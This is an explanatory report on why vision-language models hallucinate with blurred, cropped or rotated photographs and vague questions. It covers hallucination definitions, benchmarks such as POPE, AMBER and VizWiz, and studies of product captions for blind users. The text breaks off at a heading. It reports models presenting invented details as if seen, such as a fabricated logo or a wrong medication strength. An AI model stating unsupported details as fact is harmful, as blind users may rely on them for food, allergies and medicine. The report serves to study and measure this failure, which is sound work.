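# How poor images and unclear questions cause hallucination in vision-language models, and what open-ended answers add

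## What counts as a hallucination when the image or the question is unclear?

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply. People use these models to describe photographs, read labels and forms, and answer questions about whatever a phone camera is pointed at. The replies are fluent even when the image does not contain the answer, and some report things the image does not show, such as a price on a tag too blurred to read. Researchers call such a report a hallucination. Poor photographs and vague questions both leave a model with too little information. They also make hallucination harder to define, because an answer to an unclear question can be wrong, incomplete or unhelpful without inventing anything.

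### From pixels to words

Guo, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models*, divide the usual vision-language model into three parts. An image encoder cuts the picture into small patches, records each patch's position, and turns the patches into long lists of numbers. A connecting module converts those lists into image tokens, which have the same format as the tokens that the language model uses for words and pieces of words. The language model processes the image tokens together with the question's tokens and writes the answer.

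It writes one token at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

P(next token | image tokens, question, answer so far)

The model picks one of the likely candidates for the next token, adds it to the answer and repeats the step. Each choice depends on the image and the question, so a blurry image or a vague question gives the model less information, but neither stops it from generating an answer. A blurred label, for example, still yields image tokens, though less informative ones, and the model still computes probabilities from them.

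A vision-language model's answer also depends on what its language model learned from text. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes a training sequence in which the language model first learns from text alone. Developers then join it to an image encoder, using pictures with captions and then pictures with instructions. The language model therefore already has a language prior, meaning what it expects from text before it takes the image into account. "Tomato" may be a likely word after "a can of" with little help from the photograph, and a reader can't tell from the finished sentence which words came from the picture and which from the prior.

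### One soup can, six answers

Suppose someone photographs a can of lentil soup on a kitchen counter and asks, "What is this?" The right half of the can is outside the picture and the rest is blurred. You can still see the red label and read the large word "SOUP", but not the smaller line with the flavour.

The can example is invented, but Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) report in *VizWiz Grand Challenge* that its question, "What is this?", is the most common one in VizWiz, their collection of photographs and spoken questions from blind people. One of their printed examples pairs a question about a type of soup with a photograph that crowd workers judged unsuitable for answering it.

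| Answer | What kind of answer it is |
|---|---|
| "A can of soup." | Correct |
| "A can." | Omission: true, but it leaves out a legible word |
| "A can of tomato soup." | Wrong guess stated as fact: a hallucination |
| "A can of soup, possibly tomato, since the label is red." | Hedged guess: wrong, but not a hallucination |
| "A can of soup, best before March 2027." | Correct answer with an invented detail: a hallucination |
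| "The photo is too blurred to tell which soup this is." | Abstention |

A hallucination is a statement about an image, presented as an observation, that the image does not support. This is close to current usage. In *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, which describes a competition in detecting such errors, Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026) write that hallucination is generally understood as content that the visual input contradicts or fails to support. They sort cases into invention, mischaracterization, misreading, miscounting and other errors. The best-before date is an invention, and reading "SOUP" as "SOAP" would be a misreading.

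*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which go beyond it. "A can of soap" is intrinsic because it contradicts the photograph, while "tomato" is extrinsic because the photograph neither confirms nor refutes it. Unclear pictures leave a lot of room for extrinsic hallucinations. If the can had held tomato soup, "a can of tomato soup" would have been true but still a hallucination, because nothing legible supported it. A score that compares answers with the true contents of the can would mark that guess as correct.

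*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more broadly, to cover factuality errors, which conflict with world knowledge, as well as faithfulness errors, which conflict with the input. A model that calls lentils a kind of fruit makes a factuality error, but it doesn't misreport the photograph, so this report doesn't count the error as a hallucination.

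A hedged guess doesn't count as a hallucination because it isn't "made as if seen". *Tone Matters* (2026) makes the same distinction for pictures where the requested detail is missing or illegible. A response counts as non-hallucinatory if it admits the absence, refuses, or expresses appropriate uncertainty, and as hallucinatory if it fabricates specifics such as names or numbers. The hedge has to apply to the doubtful part, though. In "Possibly tomato soup, best before March 2027", the flavour is hedged but the invented date is stated as fact.

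An omission leaves out relevant content that is visible in the picture. It can make an answer less accurate or less useful, but it doesn't assert anything false. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, point out that captions are summaries, which nobody expects to cover every object in a scene. *Two Causes, Not One* (2025) uses the term differently, applying "omission hallucination" to a model that answers "no" when asked whether a spoon is in the image and the spoon is there. That denial is a false statement, unlike a description that never mentions the spoon.

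Abstention means declining to answer, or saying that the image or the question does not provide enough information to answer. A model can abstain on only part of a question, as in the table. Abstention can also be a mistake. For the soup photograph, "I can't tell what this is" would avoid hallucination but would leave out a word that anyone could read.

### Blurred picture, vague question, false assumption

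What a good answer looks like depends on where the trouble lies.

Sometimes the question is clear but the image lacks the information needed to answer it. For example, someone may ask "What flavour is this soup?" about a photo in which the can's label is too blurred to read. Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, lists several causes, including details too fine to discern, things hidden behind other things, things outside the frame, and poor-quality photographs. For most of these, Davis recommends saying that it isn't possible to tell, and for a bad photograph, saying that there is a problem with the picture. Giving the reason lets the photographer know what to change. Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020), in *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, separate content that is unrecognizable from content that is missing from the frame. A steadier hand may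 fix blur, but the photographer has to move the camera to capture the missing half of a label. A good reply about the soup would name what the picture does show, say that the flavour is illegible, and ask for a sharper photo of the whole can.

In other cases the photograph is sharp but the question lacks information. For example, a user might photograph two cans side by side and ask, "How much salt is in this?" The question is underspecified, because neither it nor the photograph indicates which can the user means. It is also ambiguous, because it has two reasonable readings that call for different answers. *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?* (2019) defines ambiguity in much the same way, as a good image and a valid question that together allow more than one interpretation. A good reply asks which can the user means, or gives both figures and says which can each belongs to.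 If a model picks the left-hand can without saying so and reads its salt content correctly, the user may be misled, but the answer is not a hallucination because the image supports it.

A question with missing words is not necessarily underspecified. Gurari and colleagues found recordings that had started late or run on, such as "oven set to thanks?", which a listener can easily understand. "What is this?" is grammatically complete but much vaguer, since the asker may want the kind of object, the flavour or the brand. The soup photograph therefore combines a poor image with a vague question.

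A false-premise question assumes something untrue of the image, as when the asker holds up a can of soup and says, "What flavour is this yogurt?" Abstaining is too weak a reply to such a question. Davis advises denying the premise and, where possible, clearing up the confusion behind it, in this case by saying that the item is a can of soup, not yogurt. People can ask these questions without meaning to trick the model. *VIABench* (2026), a set of videos from blind people, notes that their questions often don't match the scene because they cannot see what the camera has captured.

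A false premise can be hard to distinguish from a poor image. If someone asks the colour of a spoon that lies just outside the frame, the question wrongly presumes that the spoon is in view, but the image also leaves out a spoon that exists. Wang, Bingham and colleagues (2024) faced this difficulty with *HaloQuest*, a test set built to provoke hallucination. They asked crowd workers for questions that the image could not answer, and only later sorted them into false premises and insufficient context.

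### Answer formats and how researchers score them

Tests of these models use four main formats. Yes/no and multiple-choice questions are closed-ended, meaning the model picks from a fixed set of answers. The model uses its own words in the open-ended formats, which are short answers and free descriptions. The format affects the scores and determines which of the six soup answers a test can record.

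POPE, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the standard yes/no test. Its questions all follow the template "Is there a chair in the image?", and half of them are about objects that are present. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most frequent objects in the whole dataset, or from the objects that most often appear alongside those in the image. This last group, called adversarial, might include "spoon" if the soup photograph shows a bowl. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) still uses POPE.

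POPE's scores are accuracy (the share of all answers that are right), precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right), recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes") and F1, which combines precision and recall. Answering "yes" when asked about an absent spoon is the hallucination and lowers precision, while answering "no" about a bowl that is present lowers recall. A model that always said "yes" would have perfect recall but 50% accuracy, so a single POPE score can mislead.

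Multiple-choice tests usually report only accuracy. If the only options for the soup question are "tomato", "lentil", "chicken" and "mushroom", the model cannot abstain, and a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. Wrongly choosing "mushroom" is an error, but it doesn't prove that the model would have given that answer without seeing the options.

Researchers score a model's short answers by how well they match answers that people gave to the same question. If the people wrote "soup", then "can" and "beans" may both get no credit, although "can" only omits information while "beans" contradicts the label. Accuracy on short answers is therefore a poor stand-in for a hallucination rate, the share of answers that contain at least one hallucination.

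Free descriptions need a way to find the false parts. The oldest common measure is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, from Rohrbach and colleagues. A program picks out the objects that a caption mentions, maps synonyms onto a list of 80 everyday objects, and checks them against human labels and captions for the same image. Two ratios follow:

CHAIR per object = absent objects mentioned ÷ all objects mentioned

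CHAIR per sentence = sentences with an absent object ÷ all sentences

Later studies often apply the second ratio to whole captions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies it to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens, where it serves as a hallucination rate for objects. The ratio covers only the 80 listed objects, which include spoons and bowls but not cans or soup. It would therefore count an invented spoon but miss "tomato" and the best-before date.

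AMBER, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, joins free description to yes/no questions on the same 1,004 images. The prompt for the description is "Describe this image." Annotators list the objects in each picture, along with absent objects that a model is likely to imagine there. Suppose that they list a can, a counter, a kettle and a towel, and that the model mentions a can, a counter and a spoon:

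- CHAIR, the share of mentioned objects that are absent, is 1/3.
- Cover, the share of listed objects that the model mentions, is 2/4. Omissions lower this figure.
- Hal is 1, because the description contains at least one absent object. Its average over all images is the hallucination rate.
- Cog, the share of mentioned objects on the list of likely imaginings, is 1/3 if "spoon" was on that list.

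AMBER's yes/no part also covers attributes, such as colour and number, and contact between objects. It calculates precision and recall with "no" as the positive answer, whereas POPE uses "yes", so hallucinations lower recall in AMBER. The team chose images with clear content and well-defined objects, so AMBER doesn't show how poor photographs affect hallucination.

Researchers cannot use object lists to grade an answer about a flavour or a date, so many use a model judge, a language model that grades open-ended answers. Wang and colleagues built one for HaloQuest, using Google's Gemini. It receives the question, the model's response and a reference answer, extracts the main point of both answers, and checks whether they agree. Such a judge can accept many wordings of "the label is unreadable", but it can also pass a response that gets the main point right and invents a detail elsewhere. Other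 judges rate the degree of hallucination on a scale, such as the 0 to 6 scale that Chen and colleagues describe.

Test designers can make the judge's work easier by deliberately removing the answer from the image. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes images in which the text a model is asked to read is blurred, replaced with gibberish or left blank, so any specific reading must be invented.

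### VizWiz, the main source of naturally poor photographs

Most image collections come from the web, where people post their better pictures. VizWiz began as a phone app, released in May 2011, that let blind people take a photograph, record a spoken question and receive an answer from a remote helper. It collected 72,205 questions over four years. Gurari and colleagues kept those whose askers agreed to share them, removed material that might identify someone, and published just over 31,000. They also removed some blurred images that might have contained private details, so the published images are slightly clearer overall than those people sent.

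The team then collected ten new answers to each question from sighted crowd workers, who wrote a brief phrase. The workers could instead enter "Unsuitable Image" if the photograph was too poor, or "Unanswerable" if the image did not contain the answer. For about 29% of the questions, at least half of the ten answers were one of these two responses. A model can earn credit for abstaining on such a question, which few older datasets allowed. But "Unanswerable" does not distinguish a question about a label outside the frame from a question about something that was never there.

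Chiu and colleagues later added finer labels to 39,181 photographs from the same app. Five crowd workers labeled each one for blur, too much or too little light, obstructions such as a finger, bad framing, and rotation. They also marked whether they could recognize the content at all, and for 14.8% of the photographs at least two of the five could not. Researchers can use these labels to compare a model's error rates on blurred, badly framed and rotated photographs with those on clean ones.

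## How much worse do models do on blurred, cropped and rotated photographs?

The quality labels that Chiu and colleagues added to VizWiz in 2020 show how often a poor photograph makes a question unanswerable. People answered the questions, so the figures describe the photographs and not any model. Overall, 28.7% of questions were unanswerable, but this rose to 58.7% when the photograph's content was unrecognizable. Only 30.2% of the unanswerable questions came with an unrecognizable photograph. In the other cases, people could recognize what the photograph showed, but it didn't contain the answer.

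At least two of the five workers who labeled each photograph reported bad framing in 55.6% of photographs, blur in 41.0% and rotation in 17.5%. Too much light, too little light and obstructions each affected less than 6%, but just over 40% of the photographs with one of those flaws were unrecognizable. Only 8.3% of rotated photographs were unrecognizable, because a person can tilt their head. Rotation causes much more trouble for some vision-language models than for people.

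### Good answers that VizWiz marks wrong

One way to measure the effect of poor photographs is to compare models' scores on VizWiz questions about poor and clean ones. But the scoring rewards only answers that match the crowd workers' phrases, and a sensible answer can match none of them.

In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-v1.5-7B to answer 500 VizWiz questions and justify each answer. GPT-4o then wrote yes/no questions about the visual details in each explanation and checked them against the image. An explanation's visual fidelity is the share of its details that passed, from 0 to 1. For GPT-4o's own answers, average visual fidelity differed by only 0.024 between right and wrong answers, although wrong answers ought to come with less faithful explanations.

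To find out why, an annotator looked at 20 answers from each model that were marked wrong under VizWiz scoring even though their explanations scored above 0.9. Twelve of GPT-4o's answers were valid, as were five of Qwen's and three of LLaVA's. In one case, GPT-4o correctly answered "downtown Toronto", but the reference answer was "tall buildings". In another, it gave the title on a screen, "set up windows", but the reference answer was the edition of Windows.

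The 60% figure for GPT-4o comes from a small sample chosen because the marking looked suspicious, so it isn't the share of all GPT-4o answers marked wrong that were correct. Still, the marking penalized the most capable of the three models most, because its answers were more specific than the crowd's or worded differently. VizWiz accuracy can therefore understate a stronger model's ability, and a low score is weak evidence of hallucination.

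### A survey and 1,859 product photographs

In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2026) had similar difficulties with the VizWiz captions. Crowd workers differed in whether they named a product correctly and how much detail they gave, so the team wrote its own labels after asking blind and low-vision people what they wanted to know.

The survey ran in March 2025 and had 86 respondents, all screen-reader users in the United States who regularly used AI to caption images. About two-thirds said they would mostly or always use only AI, with no human helper, to read a food label, and more than 45% said the same about a medication label. Respondents also rated how often they encountered errors in product captions, from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). Accurate captions that lacked critical information were the most frequent, averaging 3.82. Captions with extra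 incorrect details averaged 3.01, and completely made-up captions averaged 2.66.

In these people's experience, omissions are more common than inventions, but they are also easier to notice. One respondent who wanted to know the colour of a lipstick heard everything on the label except the colour name, so the gap was obvious. The respondent might not have noticed if the caption had named the wrong colour.

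For their test, Garg and colleagues started with 23,431 VizWiz photographs. They kept those that contained text, unless three or more of five crowd workers had called them unrecognizable. They classed a photograph as clean if at least four workers saw no flaw, and as flawed if at least four agreed on a particular flaw. They then selected pictures of a single packaged product and recorded its type, brand and variety, such as soup, Campbell's and tomato. They searched online when unsure and discarded the photograph if they still couldn't agree. That left 729 clean photographs and 1,130 flawed ones.

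Four models captioned every photograph: GPT-4.1 (the April 2025 version), Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B. All date from 2024 or 2025 and are older than the strongest public models of December 2026. The researchers ran compressed versions of Llama and Molmo to fit their hardware.

The prompt asked for the type of container, the product, the brand, the variety and visual features such as colour. It told the models to use direct, objective language and not to mention camera artifacts such as blur or partly visible objects. This is a serious restriction for studying hallucination, because a model that followed the prompt could not reply that the label was too blurred to read. It could reply that it couldn't identify the brand, and GPT-4.1 sometimes did.

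Four researchers then judged all 7,436 captions by hand, without knowing which model had written a caption or which flaws workers had reported. They forgave small spelling mistakes and synonyms, such as "soda" for "soft drink", but were strict about brand, variety and anything that changed the meaning, such as "grilled chicken" for "fried chicken". They agreed closely on a shared sample of 200 captions (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.859, where 1 is perfect agreement).

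### Accuracy by flaw

The percentages below are the shares of captions that the researchers judged correct.

| Flaws in the photograph | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Any | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
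| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur and framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
| Framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4% | 70.5% | 47.3% | 28.1% |
| Blur, framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |

GPT-4.1 got 11 of the 729 clean photographs wrong (1.5%) and 284 of the 1,130 flawed ones (25.1%). Llama and Molmo did reasonably well on clean photographs but failed on more than half of the flawed ones. The models could evidently identify most of these products but failed to recognize many of them in poor pictures.

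Rotation alone did the least damage to three of the models and the most to Molmo, which was right about only a third of the products turned on their side. Most of the flawed photographs (59%) had more than one flaw. GPT-4.1 did worse with blur and rotation than with all three flaws, but those groups had only 75 and 132 photographs, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Rounded labels alone did not lower GPT-4.1's accuracy on flawed photographs, although several survey respondents complained about cans and bottles, whose labels curve out of sight. The model was right about 77.1% of the flawed photographs where a rounded label was the product's only complication, and 73.9% of those where the product had neither a rounded label nor a large panel of text.

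### Working through the regression

Garg and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to all 7,436 captions, to separate the effects of flaws that occur together. A logistic regression adds up effects on the log-odds of a correct caption. The odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. With GPT-4.1 as the baseline model, and a product with neither a rounded label nor a large text panel, the part of the equation for blur and framing is:

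log-odds = 3.6402 − 2.1414 × blur − 1.8610 × framing + 1.1892 × blur × framing

Blur and framing each equal 1 if at least two crowd workers reported the flaw, and 0 otherwise. To turn log-odds into a probability, compute 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds)). For GPT-4.1 this gives:

- No flaw: 3.6402, or about 97% correct.
- Blur: 3.6402 − 2.1414 = 1.4988, or about 82% correct.
- Blur and bad framing: 1.4988 − 1.8610 + 1.1892 = 0.8270, or about 70% correct.

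Blur lowers caption accuracy from 97% to 82%. The paper expresses this as an 88.3% reduction in the odds of a correct caption. That figure is much larger than the 15-point fall in accuracy because it measures the change in odds, which drop from about 38 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1.

The last term in the equation, the interaction, applies only when both flaws are present. Without it, the two separate effects would lower the log-odds to −0.3622, and GPT-4.1 would be right about 41% of the time. The positive interaction adds 1.1892, so the two flaws together lower the log-odds by less than the sum of their separate effects, probably because they destroy some of the same information. For example, if blur has already made the flavour on a soup can unreadable, cropping it out removes nothing more. A photograph with both flaws is still harder than a photograph with one.

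The combined effect looks different in percentage points. According to the regression, GPT-4.1 loses about 16 points from blur, about 12 from bad framing and about 28 from both, so the two losses simply add up. The raw shares in the table show some overlap, with losses of 20 points for blur alone, 15 for framing alone and 27 for both. The regression differs from the raw shares because it pools four models and assumes that flaws combine in the same way for each of them. A separate regression on GPT-4.1's captions alone follows the raw shares closely, giving 98%, 79% and 70% for the three cases in the list.

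Large panels of text, such as nutrition tables, lowered the odds of a correct caption by 43.5% across the pooled data. But when the photograph was badly framed, a text panel helped, perhaps because the small print contained clues to the product when the logo was cut off.

### What the wrong captions looked like

Many wrong captions named a real product that wasn't there. One cropped photograph showed a twelve-pack of Sprite Zero with the word "zero" readable but not the full brand name. GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper Zero, and the other three models called it Pepsi. In another, only "Tid" and "DS" remained of the words "Tide Pods", and GPT-4.1 and Gemini completed both words correctly. The models may well have filled both gaps the same way, using a few letters, the colours and what they had learned about common brands. The remaining letters and the familiar logo were good evidence for "Tide",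 while a blue box marked "zero" fits several soft drinks.

Some captions also described evidence for the wrong product. For a blurred can of Great Value kidney beans, Gemini reported Dole sliced strawberries in syrup and described the Dole logo, the words on the label and a picture of strawberries. Molmo reported turkey chili from a different brand. Llama got the brand right but called the product tomato soup. GPT-4.1 identified the beans correctly. Gemini's hallucinated details would make its caption more convincing to someone who couldn't see the can.

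Other failures were much milder. Llama described a box of Chewy Lemonhead & Friends candy as "Lemon Head" candy, leaving out "Chewy" and "& Friends". GPT-4.1 and Gemini named a box of Mucinex, a medicine for chest congestion, but left out "maximum strength", an omission that could matter a good deal to the person taking it. The same photograph cut off half of the letter M, and Llama and Molmo misread the brand as "Aucinex".

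A few of the captions marked wrong expressed uncertainty. For a blurred photograph of a Yoplait yogurt, GPT-4.1 described a can with a pink top and a white ribbon and added that the brand and variety were not identifiable. For the same photograph, Gemini named a Godiva chocolate, Llama a can of Dr Pepper and Molmo a bag of coffee. For a cropped box of Corn Pops, GPT-4.1 gave "likely corn flakes". The researchers marked all of these captions incorrect because none gave the user the right product, brand and variety.

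### Lower accuracy is not the same as more hallucination

Garg and colleagues measured whether a caption correctly identified the product. The errors they counted include false brands, missing varieties, hedged guesses and abstentions, and they don't report how many there were of each. GPT-4.1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 25.1%, but we can't tell from this how much its hallucination rate changed.

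The error rate can also understate hallucination, because captions that the researchers accepted could contain false details. For one photograph of Honey Nut Cheerios, GPT-4.1 gave the net weight as 595 grams and Gemini gave it as 481 grams. At least one of them was wrong, but the researchers counted both captions as correct because the product, brand and variety were right.

A diary study gives some idea of how far the two measures can diverge. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app built on GPT-4o between October and December 2024. Over two weeks each, the participants photographed whatever they liked and asked follow-up questions. The researchers sorted the replies to the 549 questions that the photographs could answer:

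- 56.6% were fully correct.
- 6.4% left something out but contained nothing false.
- 22.2% contained false information, alone or mixed with correct information.
- 10.8% were abstentions.
- The remaining 4% or so ignored the question or failed for technical reasons.

If every reply that isn't fully correct counts as an error, the error rate is 43.4%, about twice the share of replies with false content. That ratio can't be assumed to hold for the product photographs, because the task and the models were different. The diary study also didn't compare clear photographs with flawed ones, and many of its abstentions concerned privacy.

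Blur and bad framing were not assigned at random, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss in accuracy they caused. A small, shiny or awkwardly shaped package may be hard both to photograph and to identify. The regression controls for rounded labels and text panels but no other product features. Two photographs of the same kind of Mucinex box offer a cleaner comparison. Both were blurred and rotated by 90 degrees, but the camera had moved slightly in the second, bringing the whole M into view. No model fully described the first box, and three of the four got the second right. Experiments that deliberately degrade a single photograph make this kind of comparison on a large scale.

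The models would probably do worse on the full range of pictures that blind people take. The final set included only flawed photographs that at least four of the five crowd workers could caption, and the researchers dropped any product they couldn't identify themselves. The discarded photographs matter most for hallucination, because in many of them nobody can tell what the product is, and a model that names one anyway is making it up. Without those photographs, the study can't measure how often that happens.

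The two groups also differ widely in image quality. The researchers removed even mildly distorted photographs from the clean group, and the flawed group contains only pictures with a flaw that nearly everyone noticed. A slightly blurred picture presumably causes a smaller drop than the one from 98.5% to 74.9%.

The study shows that these four models misidentified many more products when the photographs had ordinary flaws, even though sighted people could still recognize the products. The printed examples show that some of the errors were hallucinations, but not how many.

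### How people find out that a caption is wrong

A sighted user can check a product caption by looking at the product. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) reports that blind users find errors difficult to detect and resort to workarounds such as cross-checking. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, more than half of the respondents said they rarely or never checked product captions with a sighted person.

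Several respondents had discovered an error only through its consequences. One used the wrong variety of lotion and learned from someone else that it had left a white cast on their skin. Another noticed that a prescription was taking too long to finish and called the pharmacy. A third recalled an app that identified canned pears as canned peaches, to which the respondent's husband is very allergic. These answers were all plausible. Respondents could more easily dismiss a caption that called green beans spark plugs, because they knew roughly what they were holding.

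The diary study contains similar cases. A participant asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mold on it, and GPT-4o said none was visible, but a friend nearby could see it. For another participant, the app misread an airplane seat number during boarding. Replies to questions about text were the most error-prone, with 34.6% containing false content, often a small mistake such as a wrong dosage or cooking time. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also found that the model would decline to read text it treated as sensitive, yet give confident-sounding answers when text was unreadable. Participants nonetheless rated the information 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness.

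A warning about the photograph would help only if it explained what was wrong. Survey respondents said that a message about an unclear picture often left them guessing whether the problem was the light, the angle or the position of the object. Only six of the 86 respondents were very or extremely confident that they would know why an app had rejected a photograph.

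## What happens when image quality is lowered on purpose?

To measure how many of a model's errors poor image quality causes, researchers take a good picture and damage it themselves. They can't learn this from natural photographs, because good and bad ones usually differ in other ways too.

Suppose a researcher has a sharp photograph of a can of lentil soup and asks a model for the flavour, offering tomato, lentil, chicken and mushroom as options. The researcher then blurs the same photograph slightly, moderately and heavily, and repeats the question each time. If the model picks lentil for the sharp version and tomato for a blurred one, the blur caused the change, because nothing else was different. (The model also has to give the same answer whenever it gets the same input, so researchers usually turn off random sampling.) Over many questions, the effect of the blur is:

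accuracy drop = accuracy on clean images − accuracy on corrupted images

Researchers call each type of damage a corruption and its strength the severity. Corruptions added by software only approximate what goes wrong in a real photograph. Most tests also apply one corruption at a time, although real photographs often have several flaws.

Most of these benchmarks are multiple-choice and measure accuracy. They leave no room for abstention, so they bear on hallucination only indirectly.

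### Warping and resampling do the most damage

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 49 image corruptions in *VLM-RobustBench*. They applied 42 of them at three severities, while the other seven, such as flipping the image, are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. They used 869 questions from MMBench, a general test of perception and reasoning, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which has harder, professional-level questions with ten options each. They prompted the models to reply with only the letter of the correct option.

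The 11 models came from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. They date from 2025 or 2026, and anyone can download them. All are much smaller than the strongest public models of December 2026. The main averages leave out two models that reason at length before answering.

The nine models scored between 85% and 91% on clean MMBench images. The table gives the average accuracy drop, in percentage points, for two of the families at low, middle and high severity.

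| Corruption | Qwen3-VL (low / mid / high) | InternVL3.5 (low / mid / high) |
|---|---|---|
| Enlargement | 2.3 / 13.1 / 28.7 | 3.8 / 17.6 / 30.6 |
| Elastic warping | 0.8 / 6.0 / 25.3 | 0.8 / 7.9 / 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 / 4.7 / 10.9 | 1.6 / 7.2 / 13.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 / 5.6 / 4.1 | 9.8 / 8.3 / 7.1 |
| Grainy (shot) noise | 0.6 / 2.2 / 5.1 | 3.3 / 6.0 / 12.4 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 / 0.4 / 6.1 | 0.6 / 1.6 / 13.0 |
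| JPEG compression | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.6 |

Enlargement scales the picture up by up to six times and fills in the new pixels by interpolation. Elastic warping distorts the picture as if it were printed on a rubber sheet. Zoom blur smears it outward from the centre, and glass blur scrambles neighbouring pixels. On MMBench, all 11 models did worst with high-severity enlargement.

Saxena and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the image encoder. Warping and resampling may produce patches unlike those the encoder learned from, while dimming or compressing a picture leaves its edges in place. The experiment doesn't test this hypothesis.

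Gaussian, defocus and motion blur are closer to what a phone camera produces. None of them was among the five most harmful corruptions for any model on MMBench, at any severity. Blur was a major cause of error in the product photographs, however. The difference may be because the Gaussian blur in this test had a radius of at most 2.5 pixels, and many MMBench questions don't depend on small print.

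Flipping the picture top to bottom lowered the nine models' MMBench scores by 10.3 points, and inverting its colours lowered them by 10.1. Some of that loss may have occurred because the answer key stayed the same when the picture changed. If a question asks for the colour of a car, a model that correctly reports the inverted colour is marked wrong. A left-to-right flip lowered scores by 6.9 points, and there too a model that correctly describes the flipped picture would be marked wrong on questions about which object is on the left.

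### Severity is a rough guide

A given corruption usually causes more errors as it becomes more severe. The MMBench results include 378 pairings of a model with a graded corruption. At low severity, 80% of these pairings lost no more than one point, compared with 25% at high severity. The number that lost more than ten points rose from 2 to 38.

More severe corruption doesn't always do more harm, though. Saxena and colleagues found that a milder version of a corruption did more harm than the next level up at least once in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. These figures include reversals where the difference was a single question, so many of them may mean little, particularly on MMMU-Pro, where most drops were small.

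Severity is a much worse guide to lost accuracy when comparing different corruptions. The mildest glass blur lowered MMBench accuracy by 8.1 points on average, far more than the heaviest JPEG compression. The researchers set the levels separately for each corruption, so "low" and "high" don't share a common scale. Still, an image that looks only slightly damaged to a person can make a model much less accurate.

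Glass blur even became less harmful as its severity rose. The researchers list only one setting that changes between levels, the amount of smoothing. Extra smoothing may have blended the scrambled pixels together, which could have made the version labelled most severe easier for the models to process.

### Right answers turn wrong, and some wrong ones turn right

When images are corrupted, the drop in a model's accuracy equals the share of answers that changed from right to wrong minus the share that changed from wrong to right. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts these two kinds of change separately, using a test called BENCH-C.

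The team began with 4,000 multiple-choice questions and had three small models answer them with corrupted images. They kept only questions on which all three models changed their answers as the severity varied, then selected for sensitivity and variety, which left 849. With 19 corruptions at five severities, each question has 95 corrupted versions, or 80,655 in all. They tested 13 downloadable models, including Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and Molmo, all older than the strongest models of December 2026.

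| | Right on the corrupted image | Wrong on the corrupted image |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the clean image | 39.9% | 12.0% |
| Wrong on the clean image | 4.8% | 43.2% |

Corrupting the images lowered accuracy from 52.0% to 44.7%, but it changed whether the answer was right in nearly 17% of cases. Of the answers that were right on the clean image, 23.2% became wrong, and of those that were wrong, 10.0% became right. The researchers chose questions that were sensitive to corruption, so these rates don't show how often it changes answers in general.

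Qwen2.5-VL had the highest accuracy on clean images, at 66.7%, and the largest drop, at 11.5 points. Emu3-Chat started at 35.2% and dropped 4.1 points. A model that gets more answers right has more correct answers to lose, so a small drop doesn't necessarily mean a model handles poor images well.

BENCH-C also records how a model divides its probability among the options. For each answer, Sui and colleagues compute the gap between the model's confidence and the outcome. The gap is 1 minus the probability of the chosen option if the answer is right, and that probability if it is wrong. A right answer given with 90% probability has a gap of 0.1, and a wrong one given with 80% has a gap of 0.8.

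When corruption turned a right answer wrong, this gap grew by 0.679 on average:

p(wrong option, corrupted image) − [1 − p(right option, clean image)] = 0.679

The second probability can't exceed 1, so the first, which the models gave to their new, wrong choices, must average at least 0.679. This means they weren't picking at random among equally likely options. The figure covers only the options on offer, so it doesn't show how confident a model would sound when answering in its own words. Sui and colleagues also warn against treating these values as calibrated probabilities.

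### When a worse picture gets a better score

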